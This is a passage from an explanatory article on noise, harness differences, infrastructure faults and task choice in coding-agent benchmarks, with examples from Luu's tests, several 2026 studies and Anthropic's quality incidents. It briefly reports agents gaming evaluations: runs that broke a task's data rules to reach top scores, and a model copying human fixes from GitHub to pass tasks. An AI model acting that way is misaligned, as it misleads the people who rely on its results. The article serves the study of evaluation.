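Luck can produce the same disagreement between people doing the same task. On compression, the standard deviation between GPT-5.5's runs was 0.075, so roughly two-thirds of runs landed within 0.075 of the average. The best combination of GPT model, effort level and caveman setting that Luu tested averaged 1.055 and the worst averaged 0.986, a difference of 0.069. Two runs of the same model often differ by more than those two averages do.

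Suppose a developer tries each of those two options once. If the results of each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.075, the difference between the two runs has a standard deviation of 0.075 × √2, or 0.106. The true gap of 0.069 is 0.65 of that, and 26% of a bell curve's area lies more than 0.65 standard deviations below its centre. The worse option would therefore score higher for about 26 in 100 developers who made this comparison, and they would recommend the wrong one.

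Three runs of each option would cut the error rate to 13%, but detecting the gap reliably takes about 19. That number comes from a common rule of thumb, 16 × (standard deviation)² ÷ (gap)², which gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The calculation here is 16 × 0.075² ÷ 0.069². For the gap of roughly 0.02 between caveman mode and normal mode, the same rule gives about 225 runs of each, so even Luu's fifty runs were too few to settle whether caveman mode improves the code.

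I don't expect the 26% to hold for coding in general. Luu picked the best and worst options after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the gap between them, and the spread comes from a third option. More importantly, the agents barely improved the program. Luu thinks a person working by hand, or giving an agent detailed directions, would do much better. A task that every model nearly fails will make the models look alike and luck look important.

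The tests also come from one person and cover only two kinds of programming. Luu says he would have spent a few more minutes on them if he had planned to publish, though he did check the outliers for cheating and interference from other programs on the machine. He tested Anthropic's models later and with fewer runs, so his comparisons between companies are weaker than those between GPT models.

### Larger studies of the same thing

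Two research teams have measured run-to-run variation on a much larger scale, and both found plenty of it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested each of three open models in two simple harnesses. They ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified at each of two *temperature* settings, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its next word. The best and worst scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination.

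At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the same words, but scores still varied between runs, with one model's ranging from 19.8% to 25.2%. Servers process many requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change which word the model chooses. The agent then continues from slightly different text, so it may open a different file and arrive at a different fix. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their length.

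The strongest combination in the study solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it would solve 76.2% at least once but only 49.1% every time, so it would solve about a quarter of the tasks on some attempts but not others. Current models score far higher and may be steadier, as the better models in this study were. But a 2-point lead from a single run, the sort that companies announce, was well within the random variation between runs for these models.

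Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied one task in more depth with newer models. The agent has to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. Each of three harnesses ran the task 52 times with GLM-5.3 Flash, a small open model, and 52 times with the larger GLM-5.3.

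The larger model was better by 0.0091 on average. This difference is 7.1 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. Yet when each model ran once, the smaller one won 28% of the time, close to the 26% from Luu's figures on an unrelated task. I think this is the best evidence that the result from his small benchmark wasn't an anomaly.

Running a smaller model three times and keeping the best result can also improve the score about as much as switching to a larger model. A single run of the larger model gave a median score of 0.7482, while the best of three runs of the smaller one gave 0.7473. This only works if you can tell which result is best and reject any that broke the rules. In the main part of the study, 10 of 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, and those ten included the seven highest scores, so developers may need to check an unusually impressive run more carefully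 than the rest.

*AgentLens* (2026) gives a real example of an average hiding variation between runs. Across five runs of one mid-range model on 32 test situations, the overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, because gains in some situations cancelled losses in others. The model passed only 15 of the situations every time and failed one every time. It passed each of the other 16 in some runs and failed it in others.

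### More runs don't fix the choice of tasks

Rerunning a benchmark reduces the error from run-to-run variation but not the error from the choice of tasks, which is often larger.

On a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, a model always solves 70, never solves 20, and solves each of the other 10 half the time, so it scores 75% on average. Only the results on those 10 tasks can change between runs. Each contributes a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for a total of 2.5, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 1.6 tasks. A single run is therefore typically off by about 1.6 points. Averaging four runs halves the error to about 0.8 points.

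Suppose they had drawn a different 100 tasks from the same large pool. The new set might contain 74 tasks that the model always solves, or 66. Across the pool, the model's chance of solving a task is 1, 0 or 0.5, with an average of 0.75. The variance of that chance is 0.7 × 1² + 0.1 × 0.5² − 0.75² = 0.1625, so the standard deviation is about 0.40. Dividing by √100 gives the standard deviation of the expected score from one 100-task set to another, which is about 0.04, or 4 points.

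After four runs, the choice of tasks causes five times as much error as chance does, and more runs of the same tasks would reduce only the error from chance. If a leaderboard shows "75% ± 1.6", that is a fair forecast of what the same tasks would give next time. For a new set of tasks, or for a developer whose work resembles the pool the tasks were drawn from, the margin is about ± 8.

Comparing two models on the same tasks helps, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends comparing models question by question instead of by their totals. The benefit depends on how much the models succeed on the same tasks, and the top models' successes may overlap surprisingly little.

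Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied in July on Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from the data company Snorkel AI. Each solved 33 of 95 tasks, or 34.7% (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*). All three solved 13 of the tasks and at least one solved 55, so 42 tasks were solved by some of the models but not all. On each of those 42, results differed for two of the three possible pairs of models, so an average pair differed on 42 × 2 ÷ 3 = 28 tasks. The standard error of the difference between two such models is √28, or 5.3 tasks, which is 5.6 percentage points.

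With an error that large, one of these models could lead another by 5 points on a new set of tasks without being better overall. The models tied, but they aren't interchangeable, because on average each solved about eight tasks that neither of the others did. Two developers will disagree about which model is clearly better if one's work resembles the tasks that only Fable solved and the other's resembles those that only GPT-5.6 Sol solved.

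### Two leaderboards that seem to disagree

Luu's colleagues kept sending him Senior SWE-Bench as proof that Anthropic was ahead. He noticed that DeepSWE, another widely cited benchmark, ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 above Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The company Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch for 91 open-source projects, while Senior SWE-Bench adapts real pull requests from 12 projects. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE runs each model four times on every task at each effort level.

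The two also grade differently. DeepSWE checks only how the program behaves. Senior SWE-Bench reports a "basic" rate for solutions that work, and a "tasteful" rate for those that also avoid bloat, follow the project's habits and compare well enough with an expert's solution. The tasteful rate decides the ranking. Seven models appear both on the leaderboard that DeepSWE (2026) published on 20 June and on the late-November version of Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*:

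| Model | DeepSWE | Senior, basic | Senior, tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 70% | 53.7% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 44.2% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 41.1% | 16.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44% | 35.8% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37% | 22.1% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 9.5% | 2.1% |

When only working code counts, the two benchmarks rank all seven models in the same order, even though their tasks differ and their effort levels sometimes do too. Counting taste reverses two neighbouring pairs, GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 with GLM-5.2. Each reversal amounts to about one point, or one task out of 95. The task-sampling error is several points, so it could easily have produced either reversal.

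The conflict looked much bigger in early July. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported a tasteful rate of 25.0% for Opus 4.8 and 15.9% for GPT-5.5, but basic rates of 39.8% and 56.8%. The two rates come from applying different grading rules to the same solutions to the same tasks, so the choice of tasks can't have been the main reason the ranking reversed.

The gap then nearly closed without any change to the models. On 30 July Snorkel went from one attempt per task to three, replaced its single AI judge with a panel of two, raised the number of tasks from 88 to 95 and ran the leading models at every effort level. GPT-5.5 rose to 29.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol rose by about 10 points, from 24.4% three days before the update (Snorkel AI, 2026) to the three-way tie for first place. It had been just behind Opus 4.8, at 25.0%, so the order that Luu's colleague had cited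 came from a difference of 0.6 points, or about half a task. Because Snorkel changed several things at once, we can't tell which change mattered most.

Luu also claims that swapping a few of DeepSWE's tasks would put Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5, and that swapping a few more would put GLM-5.2 ahead too. He is partly right. Opus 4.8 trails by 8 points, or about nine tasks. Replacing a task that only GPT-5.5 solves with one that only Opus 4.8 solves narrows the gap by two tasks, so five swaps would be enough. GLM-5.2 would need about 13. But someone would have to choose every swap to favour the trailing model, since random swaps would help GPT-5.5 about as often.

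### Differences that survive repetition

Luu calls summary scores for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models basically meaningless to him as a user, because he can choose a different model for each job and no benchmark matches his mix of jobs. That is fair for closely matched models, but not for the whole table, where Gemini 3.1 Pro comes last in every column by a wide margin. Luu also makes an exception for very large differences in capability.

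His friend Max Bittker, who runs a company that builds training tasks for AI models and has done far more benchmarking, gave him a similar reply. Bittker agreed that noise makes it easy to praise a new model and then discover you were still using the old one. But he said repeated measurement had made him confident of some differences, such as Anthropic's Opus models recovering from confusing situations much better than its smaller Sonnet models.

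Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is another such difference. In Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), Fable scored 65.5% and Opus 45.3%, each with a margin of about 6 points, so the two ranges don't overlap. Fable also beat Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE, on both measures of Senior SWE-Bench and on Luu's game task. Chance is unlikely to explain the same result on four sets of tasks with different authors and graders. In the same Mercor chart, GPT-5.3 Codex, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 41.5%, 41.3% and 40.8%, with the same margins, so the differences between those three are too small to base a choice on.

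Buyers now face a similarly close choice between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In late November, Opus 5.5 led on Senior SWE-Bench by 39.3% to 36.8%, a difference of two or three tasks. If the two models' results differ on individual tasks about as often as those of the three models that tied in July, that gap is less than half a standard error.

### When more effort made things worse

In Luu's runs, raising a model's reasoning effort sometimes made its results worse. GPT-5.6 Luna got worse at compression with every increase in effort and mostly got worse at decompression, but it improved on the game with every increase. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse at "max" than at the lower "xhigh" setting on both compression and the game. At "ultra", which is above "max", it did better than at "max" on all three tasks and cost less on compression and the game.

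Some of this could be luck, because Luu compared many models and settings, and in a large set of noisy averages a few will come out in a surprising order. A steady decline over a series of effort levels is less likely to happen by chance than a single reversal. If five levels made no difference, random results would decline at every step only once in 120 tries. Luu doesn't offer a cause, so the safest course is to test the highest setting before paying for it on every job.

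VentureBeat (2026) reported a similar result from DeepSWE, where the agents that used the most tokens, time or money did not consistently solve more tasks. But this comparison is between different models, so an expensive weak model would produce the same pattern even if extra effort helped each model individually.

### The ranking that changed when Luu took charge

On the small game task, Fable 5 did best, followed by Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. An "xhigh" run of that task uses a single prompt, costs about $10 and ends when the agent stops. Luu also tried a much larger version, directing agents over many steps and aiming for a program that could beat strong human players. GPT seemed to do better than Opus on that version.

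Opus and GPT were both useless when left alone on the larger job. When Luu directed them, Opus kept inventing explanations for what had gone wrong and acting on them, while GPT needed less prodding to stay on a workable path. A test with a single prompt gives a model little chance to go astray like this, and it can't show how well the model responds to correction. Fable 5 made the same early mistakes as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but after 15 to 20 corrections it could continue usefully on its own, which neither of them managed.

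This is the most interesting of Luu's results for anyone who works alongside an agent, but the least well measured. He doesn't report the number of runs or corrections for GPT and Opus, so the reversal could come from a few unlucky runs of the kind he warns about. A handful of people he asked, including some who prefer Claude, had noticed the same weakness in Opus. But Opus did much better than GPT on two benchmarks he knew of that test detecting or avoiding false information. He suspects that these benchmarks measure something other than bad explanations during debugging, and he admits that he may have been using Opus badly.

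That last possibility is hard to rule out, because Luu had already directed GPT models through a successful project of the same kind, a program that plays the board game Azul, and may have learned to give corrections that work well with GPT. Someone with a year of practice on Claude might run the same job and get the original ranking.

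## The same model in a different tool or with different settings

A developer who prefers GPT to Opus has usually used GPT in Codex, OpenAI's harness, and Opus in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. She has compared two products, each made up of a model, a harness and default settings. Either company can change its harness and defaults overnight without changing the model name she sees.

### What a harness does at each step

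In the web shop's invoice repair, the harness sends the model the customer's complaint along with standing instructions from the harness's maker. These instructions can cover details such as when to run the tests and how many words the model may write between steps.

Harnesses also differ in the tools they give the model. mini-SWE-agent, a minimal research harness, offers only a command line, so the model must search and edit files by typing commands. Fuller harnesses such as OpenCode and Pi add separate tools for reading, searching and editing. An editing tool expects each change in a particular format, so a model can work out the right date conversion and still fail to get it into the file. The technology blog MPT Solutions reports that the model Grok Code Fast rose from 6.7% to 68.3% on coding benchmarks when only the format of the editing tool changed.

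The harness also limits how long a command may run. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), mini-SWE-agent stops any command after 120 seconds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used the same harness with a limit of 30 seconds. If the shop's tests take a minute, an agent can run them directly under the first limit, but under the second it has to start them in the background and come back for the results.

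To make room in the context window, the harness might delete old command output, replace the early part of the session with a summary, or drop the model's earlier reasoning. It also has to either retry or give up when a tool request is garbled or the server returns an error.

The limits on a run can also differ between tools. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, a mini-SWE-agent turn ended when the agent submitted its work, or after 120 commands, $5 or 40 minutes. OpenCode had only the 40-minute limit. Turns that crashed or timed out were not retried, and the grader scored whatever file the agent had left.

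These design choices affect how agents fail. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, and both models tended to fail in the same way within a given harness. The usual problem was faulty reasoning in Goose, poor checking or running out of turns in OpenHands, and idling until time ran out in OpenCode.

### One model in several harnesses

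Some of the reported differences are large. Vaughan (2026), in *The Harness Effect*, reports that Anthropic's Opus scored 42% on CORE-Bench in a minimal harness and 78% in Claude Code. CORE-Bench is a Princeton benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested seven harnesses and three models with the same prompts, tasks and time budgets, and found that success and cost varied substantially even when the model stayed the same. In a second blog post, Vaughan (2026) reports that Qwen 3.6-flash's scores differed by 27.4 points between the best and worst of these harnesses, nearly as much as the 29.4 points between the best and worst models in a single harness. GLM 5.1's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when its harness had a fuller adapter, the code that connects the harness to the benchmark.

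A jump like that probably means the first setup was failing to deliver the model's work, not that the second made it a better programmer. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), in which agents update a project's tests after a change to its code, supports this explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 77.5% in Claude Code and 66.1% in SWE-Agent, an academic harness, but 14.1% of the SWE-Agent attempts ended in a harness failure. Opus succeeded on 77% of the remaining attempts (66.1 ÷ 85.9). The same calculation raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's SWE-Agent score from 68.6% to 76.3%, compared with 77.5% in Google's own harness. Harness failures could therefore explain nearly the whole gap, unless they mostly hit tasks that the models would have failed anyway.

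Differences are usually smaller when every harness works properly. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on 642 tasks from a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the same 80 private tasks, running each model in its own company's harness and in a neutral one called deepagents.

| Study | Model | Score in each harness |
|---|---|---|
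| *TestEvo-Bench* | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code 77.5%, SWE-Agent 66.1% |
| *TestEvo-Bench* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI 77.5%, SWE-Agent 68.6% |
| Dan and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Pi 96.6%, OpenCode 96.4%, mini-SWE-agent 95.6% |
| Dan and colleagues | Kimi K3 | OpenCode 97.7%, mini-SWE-agent 97.5%, Pi 96.0% |
| Dan and colleagues | Inkling | OpenCode 91.6%, mini-SWE-agent 89.9%, Pi 84.1% |
| Arjmandi | Claude Opus 4.8 | deepagents 50.0%, Anthropic's 48.8% |
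| Arjmandi | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's 55.6%, deepagents 54.4% |

Arjmandi found no overall advantage for a company's own harness, but the results for Opus depended on the type of task. Anthropic's harness scored 9.0 points lower on the 61 tasks from code projects and 23.7 points higher on the 19 from programming contests, which averages to 1.2 points lower across all 80 tasks. Someone who maintains a large project and someone who enters contests could therefore disagree about Anthropic's harness and both be right. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way only after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

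GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored so close to 100% that changing the harness could make little difference to their scores. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved 45 in OpenCode and 41 in Pi. Inkling, a weaker model, solved 32 in OpenCode and 21 in Pi, a gap of 22 percentage points.

*A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports on a Shandong University study that ran five models on nearly 500 tasks. Success rates with Claude Code and the roughly 100-line mini-SWE-agent were within five percentage points of each other, though OpenCode did worse. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically changed 13% of outcomes, but so did rerunning the same setup. If a stubborn bug gets fixed after a developer switches tools, the fix may be due to luck on the second try rather than the new tool.

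Extra tools can even make agents perform worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives agents a chain of requests on the same project, so their earlier mistakes carry over. It compares four models in mini-SWE-agent and in three harnesses with more tools. None of the twelve combinations of model and larger harness completed more chains than the same model did in mini-SWE-agent, though seven of the twelve differences could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 did as well in OpenHands as in mini-SWE-agent, while the small GLM-5.3-Flash did 29 points worse in Codex and more often broke things that had worked.

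A harness that crashes or mangles edits can ruin any model's score, and weaker models seem to depend more on a harness that suits them. The best recent models get similar results in most harnesses that work, though this is less certain because the studies with the smallest differences also tended to use tasks that were easy for their models.

Cost varies much more than success. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. The Shandong team found threefold differences in cost, and Golev found up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task. Cost records can be wrong. Arjmandi had to correct an earlier version of the study because its software had misread the usage data. Usage records are still missing for 58 runs, so it is unclear which harness was cheaper for Opus.

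### Memory limits, time limits and grading faults

Even with the model and harness fixed, the computer they run on can change the score. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, specifies how much memory and processing power each task should get. Anthropic's test system guaranteed each task that amount but allowed no more, according to a summary by the software company ZenML. A program that briefly needed more memory could therefore crash and cause the agent's attempt to fail.

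In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six settings for machine resources, from the exact specification to no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting. Part of the gap came from breakdowns, which occurred at a rate of 5.8% under the strictest setting, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026). Only a few points often separate the top models on such benchmarks, so a bigger machine could change which one ranks first.

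Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method. For version 4.0, it ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, set limits that no longer affected the scores, and allowed eight hours for every task.

Time limits and the rules for handling runs that exceed them can matter just as much. Arjmandi's system cancelled 81 runs for taking too long, and 22 of them had already produced a correct fix. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes and graded whatever the agent had written by then. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 tasks but passed 65 of them. If every time-out had counted as a failure, its score would have been about 85% instead of 94.9%. With the other scores unchanged, it would have dropped from seventh place to last among eleven systems.

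Grading software can also make equally good harnesses score differently. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined an airline customer-service benchmark on which a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on tasks involving the database. The general-purpose agent often ended its conversations without triggering the grader, so the system recorded about half of its attempts as failures without grading them. The gap closed when Liu graded those attempts.

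Faults like these don't always change the ranking. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re fixed defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the 19 agents tested stayed in nearly the same order.

### Faults on Anthropic's servers in August and September 2025

Working developers face a similar problem when the provider's systems change. Claude users have twice complained for weeks about a decline in quality before Anthropic confirmed one.

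The first complaints came in early August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), they were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The company began investigating in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs in the systems that run its models.

One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong context-window setup. It started on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of that model's requests. It got worse on 29 August, after Anthropic changed how it spread work across its servers, and affected 16% of them at its peak. Anthropic fixed the bug on 4 September. The other causes included a fault in the software that prepares the model's calculations for Google's TPU chips. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a status notice that also lists a bug affecting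 some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September.

A small share of misrouted requests can affect many people, because a coding agent sends a new request at every step. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a job of 50 steps has a 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or 33%, chance of including at least one that does. An article on the postmortem by the marketing agency Winsome Marketing puts the share of Claude Code users affected at about 30%. But less than 0.0004% of requests made through Google's cloud service went to the wrong server, so customers who used Claude that way had good reason to doubt other users' complaints.

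Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where it occurred. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) explains that the bugs also produced a confusing mix of reports. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. The company denied ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

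### Changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

The second time, the problem was in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from late April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes that the company had made:

| Change | In effect | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort level lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits, somewhat worse work |
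| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| New standing instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high that the program seemed to have frozen, and internal tests showed only slightly worse results at medium. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the program and later added notices at startup, but most users kept the default. Users who said that Claude Code had become less intelligent were right about the product, although the model had not changed.

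The bug came from an attempt to save money and time. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back. Instead it cleared old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic thinks the bug also made users reach their usage limits sooner.

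The faulty code got through human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments hid the problem from engineers, who took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug appeared only after a break of about an hour. A developer could trigger it every day by going to lunch, but a typical benchmark would have missed it because the agent works through each task without such a break.

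The third change was an instruction to the model to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the standing instructions one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations.

Anthropic doesn't say how many people the three changes affected, but it says they didn't affect its API, which other software uses to call the models directly. A benchmark that tested Opus 4.6 through the API in its own harness would have given the same score throughout, while people using the model in Claude Code were getting worse results.

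Because the changes reached different users at different times, they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March but couldn't reproduce the problems at first, and it gave its full explanation about seven weeks after the first change. By then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", as Fortune (2026) reported.

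### How to tell a fault from bad luck

In both episodes, many users correctly reported a decline that the company's tests had missed. But plenty of people will sincerely report a decline when nothing has changed. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of jobs and 100,000 people each give it ten jobs a week. Each week, about 3,300 of them will see it fail at least half the time by chance alone. Some will post about it, and their posts will look just like reports of a real fault.

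One developer's experience is rarely enough to show whether a change has made a tool worse. If the 3% drop from the new instruction means three percentage points on jobs that usually succeed 80% of the time, the rule of thumb that gave 19 runs for Luu's best and worst options gives 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.03², so detecting the drop would take about 2,800 jobs with the old instruction and as many with the new one. Anthropic withdrew the new instruction after four days, too soon for even a heavy user to have detected the drop. Detecting a fall from 80% to 50% would take only about 36 jobs before the change and 36 after it, but that's still weeks of work for many developers, and the two sets of jobs wouldn't be the same.

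Repeating the same tasks avoids that last problem. A developer can save a few typical tasks with their starting code, run each several times while the tool is working well, and run them again when it seems worse. If she also records the harness version and effort level, she can often see what changed. Running the same tasks through the API can help show whether the fault lies in the harness. At least one task should include a long pause, given what happened in March. Anthropic says users helped it find the faults in spring 2026 by sending feedback or posting specific, reproducible examples.

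### What to hold fixed when comparing two models

To compare two models rather than two products, a tester has to keep these the same:

- the harness and its version, including the standing instructions, tools and rules for trimming old context
- memory, processing power and time, and whether unfinished work counts
- access to the internet
- the tasks, the version of the grader and the number of attempts

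Internet access is an easily overlooked setting that can inflate scores. On an earlier version of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the human solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those. The other 114 had added almost 16 percentage points to its score on the 731-task benchmark.

Effort levels are harder to match, since one company's "high" may involve much more reasoning than another's. A tester can run each model at several levels and compare results at similar cost. More effort sometimes made the code worse in Luu's runs, which is another reason to test more than one level.

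Comparing two models in the same harness can also be unfair. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, GLM-5.3-Flash looks much worse in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent, and neither harness is neutral. It's better to run both models in at least two harnesses. If one model wins in both, it is probably stronger. If each wins in a different harness, the buyer has to choose a combination of model and harness. Dan and colleagues therefore report scores for "systems", each a particular model, harness and effort level. Epoch AI notes that Terminal-Bench lists pairs of models and harnesses for the same reason.

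Companies often leave out these details when they announce a model. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, notes that the scores published in one week of September seemed to make Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. He thinks the truth is more complicated, because companies said so little about the harnesses, prompts and tools behind the scores.

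Old scores also go out of date when the setup changes. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now distinguish changes to the tasks or computing resources, which require running every agent again, from changes to the grader, which only require regrading saved work. Developers comparing a new model with their memory of an old one rarely get such a warning. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on the same day as the instruction to write less, and Claude Code's default effort level had changed twice since February. Anyone who judged Opus 4.7 that week against their memory of Opus 4.6 from the winter was comparing different setups as well as different models.

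## Experiments that change how much the agent is told

A few experiments have kept the model, harness and settings the same and changed only what the agent is told. They hid details from it, added a file of standing instructions, or spread the requirements among simulated colleagues.

### One request in three versions

The web shop wants to offer a spring discount. Its developer could type any of these:

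- **Vague:** "Add a discount code, SPRING10, for 10% off."
- **Detailed:** "Add a discount code, SPRING10. It takes 10% off the goods but not the shipping. Each customer can use it once. It ends at midnight on 31 May, New York time."
- **Detailed, with an acceptance test:** the same text, plus "You are finished when a test order through the real checkout, with $40 of goods and $6 of shipping, charges the card $42, and a second order by the same customer charges $46."

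An *acceptance test* is a check, chosen in advance, that determines whether the work is done. In the table, "allowed" means a faulty solution fits the request as written. "Forbidden" means it violates the request, but the request includes no check that would reveal this. "Caught" means it fails the acceptance test.

| Faulty solution | Vague | Detailed | With test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts the shipping too and charges $41.40 | Allowed | Forbidden | Caught |
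| Lets a customer use the code every week | Allowed | Forbidden | Caught |
| Shows $42 in the basket but charges the card $46 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Caught |
| Keeps accepting the code in June | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Refunds $46 on an order that cost $42 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The details tell the agent what it would otherwise have to guess. The test also catches the third fault, where the agent understood the request but made a coding mistake. Nothing prevents the faulty refund, because the developer didn't think of refunds.

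An outside test is useful because agents are poor judges of their own work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ten agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% when each request built on the last. They stopped once their own tests passed, even if those tests had missed a mistake. When asked whether code was correct, they were right 53% of the time. Telling the agents once that their work was wrong, and giving them one attempt to fix it, raised the completion rate for linked requests from 51% to 59%.

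Tests the agent writes for itself can repeat its misunderstanding. If it thinks the discount covers shipping, it will write a test that expects $41.40, and its code will pass. In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests are not independent evidence, because the same system produced both the code and the tests. They also describe a "clarification spiral", in which the agent starts from wrong assumptions, the user rejects the result and adds details, and the next attempt contains new misunderstandings.

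Even a good acceptance test covers only a few cases, so an agent could get both test orders right and a $75 order wrong. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, supplies some example cases and grades the result on different ones. The shop's developer could do the same by testing the code on a third order that she hasn't shown the agent.

### Hiding details and letting the agent ask

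To measure what missing details cost, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, started from the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-4o shorten each bug report, mainly by cutting details such as code snippets and error messages. They then tested six models under three conditions:

- **Full:** the agent gets the original report and can't ask questions.
- **Hidden:** it gets the shortened report and can't ask questions.
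- **Interaction:** it gets the shortened report and has to question a simulated user, also played by GPT-4o, who has the original.

The simulated user answers only from the original report and a list of the files that need changing. If the answer isn't there, it replies that it doesn't have the information.

All six models solved more tasks when they could ask, by up to 74%, but none matched its full-information result. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, with 89% as many solved tasks as when it had the full report. The older Claude models in the study, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5, reached up to 80%, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. (The absolute rates for the two newest models differ between the paper's text and one of its tables, so these shares are safer to use.)

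The model that gained 74% by asking questions must have lost about half of its successful fixes, or more, when details were hidden. No model got above 89% of its full result by asking, so this one was at 51% or less before it asked (0.89 ÷ 1.74). By the same arithmetic, asking recovered at most about 78% of the fixes that Sonnet 4 had lost.

Those gains came from agents that had been ordered to ask. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly gave each agent either a full or a shortened report and let it decide whether to ask. They varied how strongly they encouraged asking, from saying the agent could ask if anything was unclear to saying that asking was critical to success. The table gives the share of shortened reports on which the agent failed to ask, and the share of full reports on which it asked needlessly.

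| Model | Failed to ask, mild / strong encouragement | Asked needlessly, mild / strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 18% | 8% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 10% | 0% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 66% | 0% / 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% / 94% | 30% / 4% |
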